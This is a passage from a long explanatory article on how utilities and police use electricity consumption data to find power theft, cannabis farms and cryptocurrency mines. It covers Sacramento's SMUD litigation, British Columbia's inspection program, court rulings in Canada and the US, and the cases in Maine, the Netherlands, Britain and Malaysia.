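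Endesa says AI has doubled its inspectors' success rate, yet the rate for 2024 is well below the one reported for 2018. The 2024 total may include routine checks that the earlier figures left out, but Endesa does not explain the difference. Its 2025 figure for tips is also only roughly comparable, because it counts supply points where the company took action.

In 2024 a tip from the public was slightly more likely to uncover a theft than the average inspection. Tips do less well in Britain, where a respondent to a 2025 consultation by the energy regulator, Ofgem, said suppliers investigate only 37 percent of the leads from the national tip-off service and confirm theft in 22 percent of those. Parshall also cites a much higher figure from the company that supplied BC Hydro's software. The company said more than 80 percent of the leads its customer followed up were correct, but it counted errors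 in the utility's own records as successes.

None of these figures shows how well the energy balance works by itself. The closest evidence is from pilot projects in British Columbia, which calculated the balance for about 800 homes and found 22 thefts. In 2013, data analysis of any kind produced only 8 percent of the leads at five British suppliers, while meter readers, who visit the property and can see damaged seals or strange wiring, produced 26 percent.

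### Meters and maps

The utility needs a meter at the transformer to do the balance for a street, but most grids were built without these meters because billing does not require them. Banerjee and colleagues consider a second layer of meters too expensive to be practical. Malaysia's national utility was still running a pilot project for transformer meters in 2025, according to The Vibes (2025), a Malaysian news site.

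British Columbia is an example of how cost affects what a utility can find. BC Hydro has about 295,000 distribution transformers, each serving six or seven customers on average. It first planned to install 30,000 meters on transformers and feeders, but in 2014 it decided that about 9,000 measurement points would be enough, partly because theft was already falling. With these, it could calculate the balance for each of its 1,482 feeders, but not for each transformer. Almost half of the points were switches, relays and similar devices that it could already read remotely. Another 1,000 were portable meters, which crews could move around to narrow down the location of a gap.

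Spain has gone further. Distribution companies there continuously track the energy entering and leaving each transformer station, according to *Informe al Ministerio para la Transición Ecológica y el Reto Demográfico* (2025), a report by CNMC, the country's energy and competition regulator. CNMC therefore dropped its proposal for annual inspection plans, so that companies can send staff wherever a gap appears.

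The utility also needs an accurate map of which customers each transformer supplies. If its records mistakenly assign two of the street's average homes to the next transformer, their 1,730 kWh a month will appear as unexplained energy on this street, exceeding the error margin in the example. The next street will seem to use more energy than it receives. State Grid investigates such negative losses as well as high ones, because a negative loss often means a mapping error or a faulty meter. Unmetered public equipment also adds to the unexplained energy. Twenty 100-watt street lamps lit for 12 hours a night use 720 kWh a month, which the utility has to estimate and subtract.

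Even a correct map goes out of date. *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection using Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists network changes and broken equipment among the reasons balances go wrong, and says the utility must read all the meters at the same time. In an experiment cited by Parshall, which used data from a small grid in Haiti, the typical error was 0.29 percent when the readings were within 30 seconds of each other and 1.18 percent when they were spread over 15 minutes.

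No map shows the illegal connections themselves. Endesa says nearly 60 percent of its fraud cases involve people who connect directly to the grid without a contract, which leaves no customer meter to check. It has also found cannabis growers using cables more than a kilometer long, so the building with the lamps may be several streets from the transformer with the gap.

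## What did ten years of searching find in Sacramento?

From 2014 to 2024, police in Sacramento, California, looked for cannabis farms by regularly asking the local electricity utility, SMUD, for lists of homes that used a lot of power. In September 2022, a nonprofit called the Asian American Liberation Network sued SMUD and the city to stop the practice. The lawsuit made public an unusually detailed record of how such a search works over many years.

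Much of that record is in the *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence*, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented the petitioners, filed in March 2025. It summarizes 91 numbered requests and disclosures from November 2014 to December 2023. Most involve the Sacramento police, but the county sheriff's office and the police in neighboring Elk Grove and Rancho Cordova also asked for lists.

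### From a zip code to a police visit

According to the City of Sacramento, a police captain set up the program with SMUD around 2014, after a rise in violent crime and dangerous building conditions linked to cannabis farms. The city argued that officers who waited for public complaints would often find a farm only after a fire or a robbery.

By 2023, a civilian employee of the police was sending SMUD requests about every three months, one for each of about two dozen zip codes. SMUD replied with the name, address and previous month's consumption of every residential customer above a threshold. Some zip codes extend beyond the city, so the employee deleted the addresses outside it and sent the list back. SMUD's analysts then searched the remaining homes' readings for the 12-hour or 18-hour blocks of electricity use that grow lamps produce, and returned a final list. The employee removed the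 names and passed the addresses on. The city told the court that its officers never saw the longer lists, and that SMUD never gave the city the hourly readings.

The police response depended mainly on how much power the home used. If it used between 2,800 and 8,000 kWh a month, the police usually sent a letter warning that someone might have grown cannabis there illegally. The letter gave the customer 30 days to correct any violation and contact a sergeant. If nobody replied, the police usually asked SMUD for newer figures, and investigated if the pattern continued. If the home used more than 8,000 kWh a month, or the police had dealt with the owner or tenant before, officers generally skipped the letter. They looked at the house from outside, checked public sources such as Google Maps, and applied for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

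A letter can close a farm without a raid, but it leaves no proof that the farm existed. If the pattern disappears within the 30 days, a grower may have packed up, or an innocent household may have turned off a heater.

Analysts relied partly on judgment to identify patterns. On a list of 43 addresses from February 2022, an analyst marked some homes as "patterned", some as "flat", and others with a question mark that meant "possible heating but pattern good enough not to delete". Analysts could not look far back for confirmation, because SMUD keeps a customer's hourly readings available for only about 30 days. Some lists had a column for "lights", apparently an estimate of how many lamps each home was running. SMUD calls such interpretations of a pattern guesses, but its lists from 2016 simply labeled homes as "growing".

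The search also found possible cryptocurrency mines. On three lists from 2021 and 2022, an analyst wrote "bit coin?" or "Bitcoin?" beside an address. One of these lists also contains the notes "4 kw flat" and "6 kw flat". A constant 4 kW is close to the draw of a single mining machine.

### A falling threshold

The Sacramento police lowered the threshold four times. The table shows when each level first appears in their requests and the constant load that would reach it.

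| First request | Threshold (kWh a month) | Equivalent constant load |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | 7,000 | 9.6 kW |
| April 2015 | 5,000 | 6.8 kW |
| April 2017 | 4,000 | 5.5 kW |
| January 2019 | 3,000 | 4.1 kW |
| February 2022 | 2,800 | 3.8 kW |

The first figure is an interpretation. The officer wrote "7 Kwh or more" on the form. Taken literally, that is less than a third of a day's use in an average American home. Officers later wrote "4kWh" when they meant 4,000 kWh a month, so this one probably meant 7,000. But the officer may have meant a load of 7 kW, which SMUD used as an additional test in September 2018. The later steps overlapped. In 2017, police teams in different parts of the city used 4,000 and 5,000 kWh at the same time, and 3,000 became standard only in October 2019.

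The city says growers switched to more efficient equipment to avoid detection. This is plausible, but it can't explain the whole reduction. With the 30 percent saving that Leichliter and colleagues measured, a farm that used 7,000 kWh a month would still use about 4,900 kWh after switching to LEDs, far more than 2,800 kWh. Many growers must also have run fewer lamps, or the police must have started targeting smaller farms.

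There is some evidence that the police were widening their search. In May 2016, an officer told SMUD that a lower minimum would be fine if it could "capture more and still almost guarantee a grow". In April 2019, an analyst sent the police four addresses in one zip code and commented, "This is scraping the bottom of the barrel". Two days later, another officer asked for homes that used between 3,000 and 3,999 kWh.

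### From hundreds of addresses to a handful

In June 2016, SMUD sent the police a list of 222 addresses in four zip codes, all labeled "growing". In August 2019, it sent only 21, although the police had asked about 16 zip codes and had lowered the threshold from 5,000 to 4,000 kWh. In the four zip codes on the 2016 list, the number of addresses had fallen from 222 to one.

Most of the 2016 addresses were in zip code 95824, which also appears on many later lists, so it shows the trend best.

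| List sent to Sacramento police | Threshold (kWh a month) | Addresses in 95824 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 5,000 | 155 |
| September 2017 | 5,000 | 212 |
| February 2018 | 5,000 | 72 |
| September 2018 | 4,000 | 54 |
| August 2019 | 4,000 | 0 |
| November 2019 | 3,000 | 9 |
| September 2020 | 3,000 | 4 |
| August 2022 | 2,800 | 3 |
| December 2023 | 2,800 | 3 |

Changes in how SMUD made the lists may explain part of the decline. In September 2018, it sent the police two lists totaling 533 addresses. Eleven months later, it found only 21 using the same threshold. So many farms are unlikely to have closed that quickly. The employee who compiled the 2018 lists described a formula that combined monthly use with peak load, and may not have checked every home for a lighting pattern.

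The June 2016 list is easier to compare with those from November 2019 onward, because an analyst seems to have picked out the likely farms in each. In ZIP code 95824, the number of likely farms fell from 155 to nine or fewer, even though the later lists used a lower threshold, which should have caught more. This suggests that the number of large farms paying for their power really fell.

The count of 21 addresses in August 2019 was also unusually low. When the police asked for homes that used more than 3,000 kWh that October, the number of addresses rose from one to 25 in the 95823 zip code and from nine to 36 in 95822. A list from June 2020 has 93 addresses across the city, but the lists shrank again after that.

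### Ten thousand heavy users and four suspicious patterns

From 2020 on, EFF's summary often shows how many homes remained after each step. These are four of the searches:

| Request | Threshold (kWh a month) | Homes above threshold | Of these, inside the city | On the final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 3,000 | 2,619 | 970 | 76 |
| August 2022 | 2,800 | 1,515 | 595 | 32 |
| July 2023 | 2,800 | 10,238 | 4,807 | 4 |
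| October 2023 | 2,800 | 1,282 | 500 | 10 |

In the July 2023 search, SMUD sent a list of 10,000 addresses, followed by another 238. The police employee cut these to 4,807 and returned the shorter list. Nearly seven weeks later, a SMUD employee sent back four addresses with the message "here are the lucky winners with pattern usage". For every home that looked like a farm, about 1,200 others in the city had exceeded the threshold, so a list based on monthly totals alone would have been almost useless to the police.

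It is unclear why the first list was so long. Summer air conditioning alone does not seem to explain it, because the August 2022 request covered the same season at the same threshold and produced only 1,515 addresses. A different employee was running the searches by 2023 and may have set them up differently. An earlier search, in April 2019, had included every home that exceeded the threshold at any time in the previous year. The October 2023 search may therefore be more typical, but it still found 50 heavy users in the city for each home with a suspicious pattern, compared with about 13 in September 2020.

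The final lists were still short in 2024. The City of Sacramento told the court that SMUD identified nine customers in March, six in August and nine in December. The police had sent their last request that November.

### Why did the lists shrink?

Enforcement probably explains a large part of the decline. From 2018 to 2023, the police carried out 575 search warrants that originated in SMUD data. The city says officers seized an illegal crop in 97 percent of these searches, which would be about 558 farms. The longest earlier lists had only a few hundred addresses, so the raids could have removed most of the farms on them, unless growers quickly opened new ones.

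Growers also seem to have adapted by keeping their electricity use just below the threshold. When the police lowered it from 4,000 kWh to 3,000, the lists grew. But some of the farms this added may always have been small, and a lower threshold also adds more innocent households.

Others may have dropped off the lists by bypassing their meters. The SMUD unit that compiled the lists also investigates theft, but it is unclear how many growers bypassed their meters. If many did, the lists would get shorter even if there were just as many farms.

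Growers could also have left the city. They probably didn't move to Elk Grove, just to the south, because the lists for that city's police shrank from 101 addresses in January 2019 to 19 in March 2020. They may have gone farther, perhaps to the regions where the Berkeley study found indoor growing increasing, but the study's published summary has no information on where those growers came from.

Legalization is the hardest cause to assess. Californians voted to legalize recreational cannabis in November 2016, and licensed shops began selling it in January 2018. The longest list for 95824 dates from ten months after the vote, so the vote alone did not drive growers out. The steep fall came in 2018 and 2019, when illegal growers faced both licensed competitors and more police raids. Separating these causes would require counting farms without SMUD's lists, for example by inspecting a random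 sample of homes.

### How often was the suspicion right?

In its court brief, the city used a figure of about 97 percent for two different claims. In one passage, it said that nearly 97 percent of its investigations into illegal cannabis farms began with SMUD data. In another, it said that 97 percent of the 575 warrants based on SMUD data ended in a seizure. It cited the same expert report for both claims.

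If the first claim is correct, it shows how much the police depended on the lists, but not that the lists found most of the city's farms. A police team that receives a new list every three months will naturally start most of its investigations from it, even if the lists miss many farms.

The second claim is about accuracy only at the last stage, since officers applied for a warrant after they had investigated the address and found further evidence. The 97 percent excludes homes that received only a letter and homes that officers looked at and dropped. The court filings do not include the number of different homes on the final lists, so we cannot calculate how often SMUD's suspicion was right. If the successful warrants, about 558 in all, came from 1,000 flagged homes, at least 56 percent of the flags were right, compared with at least 19 percent if they came from 3,000. These are minimums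 because some of the other homes could also have been farms.

The petitioners cited a much larger number, 33,000 tips from SMUD to the police. Most of these tips cannot have been about homes that an analyst considered suspicious, because the seven longest sets of unchecked addresses in EFF's summary, sent between September 2020 and November 2023, add up to about 24,600. These sets include homes outside the city, and many households probably appear several times. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people the police suspected, but a more useful measure of lost privacy, since each entry is a time SMUD gave a customer's details to the police.

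### Mistaken visits and unequal penalties

Some of the people suspected were growing nothing illegal. Officers came to the home of Alfonso Nguyen, one of the petitioners, looking for a cannabis farm that did not exist. SMUD replied that Nguyen was not one of its ratepayers and that none of the petitioners had been subject to the data sharing they complained of. The number of similar visits is unknown.

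The petitioners listed many innocent reasons for high use, including electric heating, a heated swimming pool, Christmas lights and vegetables growing in a tent. The city used these examples in its own defense, arguing that because so many activities can raise a household's consumption, the monthly total reveals very little about anyone's private life. That may be a reasonable legal argument, but in making it the city also conceded that high consumption is weak evidence of a cannabis farm.

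The petitioners also argued that the program harmed Asian residents in particular. They said that about 86 percent of the city's penalties for cannabis growing fell on owners of Asian descent. They pointed to a 2017 email in which a SMUD employee told the police that a house had "just started growing recently and is Asian". They alleged that in 2018 the police returned a list to SMUD after removing every name that didn't sound Asian.

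SMUD denied discriminating. It said its employee was responding to a tip that already described the suspects as Asian, and that there was no evidence SMUD had helped select names from the 2018 list. The city pointed out that its civilian employee removed customers' names before officers received the addresses. This would limit bias at that stage, but officers could still learn who lived in a house once they began investigating.

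The 86 percent is far above Asian residents' share of the city's population, but that alone doesn't show how much of the disparity came from biased policing and how much from who owned the houses with farms. Police's choice of zip codes to search may also have contributed. They repeatedly requested lists for 95824 from 2015 onward, while some other parts of the city do not appear in their requests until 2019.

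### The court's decision

The main legal question was whether SMUD was allowed to share the lists. A California privacy statute prohibits publicly owned utilities from sharing a customer's consumption data without consent, except in certain cases, such as when another law requires it. SMUD and the city relied on the state's Public Records Act, which requires a utility to give such data to a law enforcement agency that requests it "relative to an ongoing investigation".

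The city argued that its search for cannabis farms was a single, continuous investigation into violations of its growing rules. The petitioners replied that officers had no particular suspect or crime in mind when they asked for the lists. Several officers testified that they began investigating only after they received a list. In March 2019, one of them asked SMUD for heavy users in three zip codes and explained, "I'm trying to find a property to start working."

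In November 2025, the Sacramento County Superior Court agreed with the petitioners that routine requests for every heavy user in a zip code, without any report or other sign of a crime, are not part of an ongoing investigation. It therefore found that SMUD had breached the privacy statute.

The petitioners lost on their other main claim, that the program was an unreasonable search under the California constitution. The city relied on *People v. Stanley*, a 1999 case in which a utility, at police request, installed a meter on a pole outside a house. The meter showed that much more electricity was reaching the house than the utility was billing for, and police later found cannabis inside. An appeal court ruled that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the quantity of electricity a utility delivers to their home. The city argued that the information it received was no more revealing,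 because SMUD gave it monthly totals and a judgment about the pattern, but not the underlying readings.

The claim against the city also failed. The city had argued that the privacy statute restricts the utility that discloses the data and places no duty on the agency that requests it. The court entered judgment in January 2026. It is unclear whether either side has appealed.

Under the court's reading of the law, a public utility in California can't search all its customers' readings to supply the police with suspects. The ruling on zip code lists does leave room for SMUD to keep answering requests about individual customers whom the police already suspect.

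## What did other searches for cannabis farms find, and what limits did the law set?

British Columbia law allows the kind of bulk list that the Sacramento court ruled out in California. Since 2006, the province's towns and cities have been able to ask for the address of every home that uses more than a set amount of electricity, without first suspecting anyone.

### A threshold written into law

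British Columbia's *Safety Standards Act* (2003) requires an electricity distributor, on written request from a local government, to supply the account holder's name, the address, and the home's consumption for the latest billing period and the 24 months before it. The *Electrical Safety Regulation* (2004) sets the consumption threshold at 93 kWh a day, averaged over one billing cycle. That comes to 2,790 kWh in 30 days, three times what the average home in the province used when the rule was new.

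This threshold is low enough to catch a modest farm. An average home that uses 31 kWh a day and adds six 1 kW lamps, lit for 12 hours, would reach 103 kWh even without fans or cooling. But many households that grow nothing also exceed the threshold. In Nanaimo, a city on Vancouver Island, 3,986 homes exceeded it in a single month, apparently May 2009, according to Electricity Forum's *High power rates can mean potential grow-ops*. That was about one home in eight, based on the 33,525 occupied dwellings counted in the 2006 census. A city building inspector suggested that poor insulation and the spread of heat pumps might be partly responsible.

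Very few of those homes can have been farms. In *The Increasing Problem of Electrical Consumption in Indoor Marihuana Grow Operations*, Diplock and Plecas estimated in 2011 that British Columbia had about 13,200 indoor farms, and that about 6,300 of them paid for their electricity. The estimate is rough because it scales up the number of police cases with a formula based on how profitable growing is. Nanaimo had about 2 percent of the province's homes. If it also had 2 percent of the paying farms, it would have had about 130, or 3 percent of the addresses above the threshold. At the time, 18 municipalities had requested their lists, but Nanaimo had not.

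The published totals for other places are hard to reconcile. The Globe and Mail's *Innocent ratepayers caught in grow-op war* reports that BC Hydro counted 15,213 residential accounts with unusually high electricity use across British Columbia in one year, about a third of them in the Lower Mainland, the region around Vancouver. Surrey's deputy fire chief spoke of about 10,000 addresses in Surrey alone, one city in that region. The two counts may have used different thresholds or covered different periods.

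### Surrey's inspections

The law's official purpose is electrical safety. Growers often install their own wiring and overload it. The City of Surrey's *Eliminating Residential Marijuana Grow Operations* (2005) put the risk of fire at 24 times that of a regular home, though Diplock and Plecas later gave a much lower figure of at least five times. Either figure gave the city grounds to send electrical inspectors, who could enter a home on weaker evidence than the police needed for a criminal search.

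Surrey tried this from March to June 2005, before the province changed the law. A team of two police officers, a firefighter and an electrical inspector followed up old police tips and visited homes with unusually high electricity use. Of 126 sites, the team cut off power at 78 and ordered repairs at 11. It found meter bypasses at another 30 and referred them to the police or BC Hydro. It also disconnected homes whose occupants refused an inspection.

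The City of Surrey made the program permanent and reported cumulative totals in *Expanded Electrical and Fire Safety Inspection Program* (2006), *Update on the Surrey Electrical Fire Safety Inspection Program (EFSI)* (2010) and *Update on the Electrical Fire Safety Initiative Program* (2012). The 2006 total covers every home inspected, while the later two cover homes the team "rendered safe".

| From 2005 until | Homes | Power disconnected | Repair notice only |
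|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | 353 | 264 | 39 |
| December 2009 | 1,144 | 912 | 232 |
| December 2011 | 1,461 | 1,005 | 439 |

In the first period, the team found faults serious enough to disconnect the power or order repairs in 86 percent of the 353 homes it inspected. The share that were cannabis farms may differ, although the city said that the vast majority of the homes showed signs of one. The figure also doesn't measure the accuracy of consumption data alone, because the city chose which homes to inspect after receiving 1,698 electricity records. It kept selecting homes this way after the new law gave it longer lists. According to CTV News, a judge noted in 2008 that BC Hydro had sent Surrey the records of about 6,000 properties since 2006, and that the city had picked about 1,000 of them for inspection. Municipal staff first checked each home's history and looked for other explanations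 of its high use.

The best overall figure comes from the Globe and Mail, which reported that ten Lower Mainland municipalities with similar programs carried out 3,528 inspections between 2005 and 2009 and found safety violations linked to cannabis growing in 2,311 homes, or 66 percent. Even after screening, about one inspection in three found no such violation.

Surrey's inspections found fewer farms over time. Subtracting the 2009 totals from those for 2011 leaves 93 disconnections and 207 repair notices over two years. In the city's 2012 report, a repair notice means that inspectors found dangerous wiring but no evidence of a farm. These notices made up one in five of the team's results up to 2009 and more than two in three afterward. The later inspections may still have prevented fires.

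### Did the farms close?

The number of confirmed farms in Surrey fell from 445 in 2007 to 82 in 2011, according to Surrey Now-Leader's *Stamping out marijuana grows*. The city credited its inspections, but it was also inspecting less. It had two teams in 2007 but only one from 2008, which handled 10 to 15 cases a week in 2010 and expected to handle 6 to 10 in 2012. The city said it had cut back because BC Hydro's data was producing fewer cases, which suggests a real decline in farms that paid for large amounts of power.

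Peace Arch News (2007), a local paper, reported that 280 of about 1,000 homes on a list from January 2007 had returned to normal electricity use by the time the team checked. Some of these were probably farms that had closed before anyone could inspect them, but a January list would also include electrically heated houses whose use fell in spring.

Other growers cleaned up after receiving notice of an inspection. The Act gives the occupant two days to reply to a written notice, and a Surrey police spokesman told CTV News that most homes had been "sanitized" by the time the team arrived. Some growers removed the plants and equipment but left soil and pots. Police kept meeting the same professional cleaner at different houses. Even when the team found live plants, the police seized them without laying charges. The program could therefore close a farm quickly, but the city's count of "confirmed"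 farms includes homes where inspectors saw only traces of one.

In police cases from parts of British Columbia between 2006 and 2010, about 52 percent of farms were stealing electricity, more than double the share from 1997 to 2003. Diplock and Plecas suggest that the inspections may have contributed to this, because bypassing the meter keeps a farm off the list of heavy users. Plecas had helped to start Surrey's program, so this suggestion went against his own interest. Farms had also grown larger, which gave the growers still in business more reason to steal, since both their bills and their risk of detection rose. Growers who stole power in these cases ran about 36 lamps each, compared with 22 for those who paid.

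The rise may also exaggerate how many growers switched to theft. If safety inspectors close the farms of growers who pay for their power before the police find them, thieves will make up a larger share of police cases even if no grower changes behavior. BC Hydro's 51 percent figure has a similar problem because it covers farms that came to the attention of its own field inspectors, whose work includes investigating theft.

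### Inspection bills and the right to refuse

Surrey charged about $3,200 for an inspection that found evidence of growing, and Mission, a smaller municipality to the east, charged $5,200. By the time of the Globe and Mail's report, Surrey had collected $5.3 million. The city presented it as an advantage that the program paid for itself, but this also meant that the program depended on finding violations.

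Stacy Gowanlock, a Mission resident, was billed $5,200 after an inspection of about 15 minutes. The 4,500-square-foot house had a pool and a hot tub, and six children lived there. Gowanlock later heard from more than 100 other residents who had been billed but not charged with a crime. Some of them may have been growing cannabis, since the programs could bill people without prosecuting them. But the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA) said that inspectors who found no plants had treated mold, hooks on a wall and mud from potted plants as evidence of a farm. In one complaint, the room that inspectors found suspicious was empty because it was due to be painted before a baby arrived. Mission's fire chief replied that the municipality charged no fee if there was a legitimate reason for the high power use.

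In 2011, residents brought a class action against the District of Mission. According to BCCLA's *Class-Action Lawsuit Launched Against District of Mission's "Grow Op" Inspections* (2011), the district had found many people in violation of its bylaw even though they had no cannabis farm.

Jason Arkinstall and Jennifer Green, a couple in Surrey, had already challenged the inspections. They were willing to let in the electrical inspectors, but not the police officers who came with them without a warrant. The city cut off their power, and they moved to a hotel with their young son. They denied ever having grown cannabis. CTV News reported that the house had an indoor pool, a steam room, a hot tub, a greenhouse and central air conditioning, which offered another explanation for their electricity use.

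The trial judge ruled in 2008 that the safety inspections were reasonable but that police needed a search warrant to join them. In May 2010, the province's Court of Appeal struck down the power to inspect these homes without a warrant. According to BCCLA (2010), the law had let municipal inspectors demand entry to anyone's home if they suspected cannabis growing. The court held that officials should first have to show some evidence that a home violates the safety code. It also agreed with the couple that the visits carried an "aura of criminality", because inspectors chose homes for their high electricity use rather than at random.

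The ruling restricted entry to homes but not access to the data. As of March 2026, the Act still allowed municipalities to request heavy users' addresses and pass them to the police. Surrey's program continued after the ruling, and a warrant requirement probably made little difference to most visits. The fire chief said occupants had refused entry at only four of the 1,140 homes examined by January 2010.

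### A recorder on the power line

A list of heavy users is a poor way to find cannabis farms that steal their power. One utility in York Region, north of Toronto, disconnected 191 such farms in 2002. Measuring the current in a house's supply line can reveal them. The Supreme Court of Canada considered such a measurement six months after the ruling on Surrey's inspections.

Police in Calgary, Alberta, suspected that Daniel Gomboc was growing cannabis at home. They asked the electricity company to fit a digital recording ammeter, which records the flow of current over time, to the line supplying his house. According to the Canadian law firm Deeth Williams Wall, such a recorder generally reveals a farm by its lighting cycle. The police had no warrant for the recorder, but they used its data to get a warrant to search the house. The search led to convictions for producing cannabis and possessing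 it for sale, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Gomboc (D.J.)* (2010).

The court upheld the use of the recorder by seven votes to two, but the seven judges did not fully agree on why. Four found that the data revealed too little about life inside the house for Gomboc to have a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The other three gave weight to an Alberta regulation that let the utility share customer information with police unless the customer had asked for confidentiality, which Gomboc had not done. The decision therefore gives less support to secret recording in a province without such a rule.

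In Gomboc, unlike in the Surrey case, the police already suspected a particular house, and nobody entered it until they had a warrant. Neither ruling required officials to get a warrant before looking at a customer's electricity use.

### Heat, smart meters and the US Constitution

The main US ruling on technology that detects cannabis farms concerned thermal imaging. In 1992, federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in a house in Oregon and scanned it from across the street with a thermal camera. The garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the house. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

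In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the scan was a search. Under the decision, the government generally needs a warrant to learn details of a home with a device that is not in general public use, if it could otherwise have learned them only by going inside. The agents' lawyers had argued that the camera detected only heat leaving the walls. The majority replied that even crude information about the inside of a home is private, and that better devices would reveal more.

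Police could still use electricity bills after the ruling. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the tips and bills justified the warrant without the scan. The Court also distinguished homes from industrial sites, which have less constitutional protection, so Kyllo gives less protection to someone growing cannabis in a warehouse. It is unclear how well the condition about public use will hold up now that anyone can buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

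The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, later applied similar reasoning to smart meters in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville, a city in Illinois, owns its electricity utility, which collected residents' readings every 15 minutes and kept them for up to three years. A citizens' group sued in 2011, arguing that this was an unreasonable search. The court agreed that collecting the readings was a search, because frequent readings can reveal what people are doing at home. But it found the search reasonable without a warrant, given the city's interest in modernizing the grid and the limited intrusion on privacy.

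The decision concerned readings that Naperville collected to run its grid, not to find evidence of crimes, so it does not mean that police can freely search the same data for cannabis farms. Utility Dive, a trade publication, noted that the judges cautioned that the result might be different if the city took readings more often or if the police could get them more easily.

The frequent power readings that give the best evidence of a cannabis farm also reveal the most about what people do at home.

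### Maine rejects automatic reporting

In 2024, Versant Power, an electricity company in Maine, asked state regulators to let utilities report suspected illegal cannabis farms to the police on their own initiative. Under the existing rules, Versant could give the police customer information only in response to a subpoena, a formal legal demand for records. By August, it had received subpoenas covering at least 50 suspected locations, according to Maine Public (2024).

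Versant said it had a high success rate in identifying illegal farms, but Maine Public, which reported the claim, gave no percentage. If the rate mostly covers addresses that police had already named in subpoenas, it would probably be much lower in a search of all customers, because farms are far rarer among them.

According to Bangor Daily News (2024), the company's lawyer argued that police would provide a second check, because a utility's report would not be enough to justify a raid and police would drop the case if they found a legitimate reason for the high use. This would protect innocent customers from raids, but not from a police investigation.

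The proposal had political support. ABC News' *Utility company's proposal to rat out hidden marijuana operations to police* quoted Susan Collins, a US senator from Maine, who said that cooperation from electric companies could greatly help county sheriffs. Others had doubts. Derek Davidson, on the regulators' staff, considered whether a threshold for spikes in consumption might work, but pointed out that some legitimate customers "just have astronomical usage". A representative of Central Maine Power, the state's other large electricity company, called the idea an "eerie line" to consider.

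A threshold for spikes would also flag households that had just installed a car charger or a heat pump, unless the utility waited several months before reporting anyone.

In August 2024, Maine's three-member Public Utilities Commission unanimously rejected the proposal. ABC News' *Maine regulators reject utility proposal to report suspected marijuana grow operations* reported that the commissioners worried police would target customers with legitimate reasons for using a lot of electricity. Maine Public reported that the commission thought the proposal violated customer privacy, and that one commissioner thought identifying suspects should be up to the police.

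The decision left the existing system in place, so police in Maine can still use electricity records against a suspect. Court records show that Central Maine Power had received subpoenas in four of five public federal cases by then. But someone outside the utility has to suspect the address first, so a farm that attracts no tip, complaint or investigation can remain hidden even if its electricity bill is conspicuously high every month.

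### The Netherlands: fewer tips, fewer farms found

Dutch grid companies look mainly for stolen power. They respond to tips and can measure the load on shared cables, as Enexis did in the case that led to the 2018 judgment.

Dutch police closed 1,060 farms that were stealing electricity in 2022, down from 1,800 in 2021, according to figures from grid companies in DutchNews.nl's *Fewer marijuana plantations were busted last year* (2023). The companies did not believe the number of farms had fallen. Their spokesman said people were sending fewer tips and growers were getting better at hiding. Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, also reported fewer tips at Stedin, which operates the grid in Utrecht and much of the western Netherlands. Stedin helped close 266 farms in 2022.

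These counts do not separate farms found through grid measurements from those found through tips. The companies' explanation implies that tips started many of the cases, since a drop in tips would otherwise have had little effect. The farms were large enough for grid measurements to find. Stedin estimated that its 266 farms had stolen 16 million kWh, or about 60,000 kWh each. Over a year, that is a constant load of nearly 7 kW, several times the margin of error in the earlier example of a 50-home transformer. A company that measured every transformer and had accurate records of the connected homes should have been able to detect many such farms without a tip.

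The decline has continued. The Dutch national police dismantled 895 cannabis farms in 2024 and 759 in 2025. These figures are probably not comparable with the grid companies' figures, which cover only farms that stole power. Without knowing how many addresses the police and grid companies checked, we can't tell how much of the fall came from fewer farms and how much from less searching.

### A British cannabis raid finds a bitcoin mine

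In May 2021, West Midlands Police raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, near Birmingham, expecting to find a cannabis farm. They had heard that many people visited the unit at different times of day. Officers could see wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. Inside, they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin with stolen electricity.

The police correctly inferred that the unit was using a suspicious amount of power, but the load was mining machines rather than grow lamps. Nearly all the electricity used by lamps or mining machines becomes heat, and both need ventilation to remove it, so a single thermal image cannot reliably distinguish them. Repeated images, or a recorder on the supply cable like the one in the Gomboc case, might have shown that the load, unlike grow lamps, never switched off.

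## How did Malaysia find nearly 14,000 premises stealing power for mining?

Malaysian officials search for cryptocurrency mines deliberately, unlike the police in Sandwell, who found a bitcoin mine by accident. Between 2020 and August 2025, the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), caught 13,827 premises stealing electricity for mining, and lost 4.57 billion ringgit (RM), or about $1.1 billion, to the thefts. The energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, gave parliament these figures in November 2025, according to New Straits Times' *TNB loses RM4.57b to illegal crypto mining premises* (2025). The average loss was about RM330,000 ($80,000) per premises.

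In May 2026, a deputy energy minister estimated that these thefts cost the country RM700 million a year, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). This roughly matches the earlier total, which works out to about RM800 million a year. In DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025), Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, says the earlier total is likely a lower bound because it leaves out undetected mines and long-term damage to transformers and cables.

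### Why miners steal the power

Bitcoin mining is legal in Malaysia if operators obtain their power properly and pay taxes, as Weeks, Chan and Ismail explain in *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid* (2025). The Finance Ministry treats the proceeds as taxable business income, according to Bernama's *Income From Crypto Activities Subject To Income Tax Act 1967*. Stealing the electricity carries a fine of up to RM1 million, five years in prison, or both for a first offense, and up to RM5 million and ten years for a repeat offense.

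Two raids show why miners risk stealing power. In October 2025, officials found 50 machines above a row of shops in Klang, near Kuala Lumpur, and estimated that they used nearly RM50,000 of electricity a month, or about RM1,000 each. In July 2026, police in the southern state of Johor seized 71 machines that had mined between RM80,000 and RM100,000 of cryptocurrency in about a month, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). That is RM1,100 to RM1,400 per machine. If the Johor miners had also paid about RM1,000 per machine for power, electricity would have taken 70 to 90 percent of their revenue. The rest would have had to pay for rent at four premises, the machines themselves, and about RM5,000 for each of the three men police arrested.

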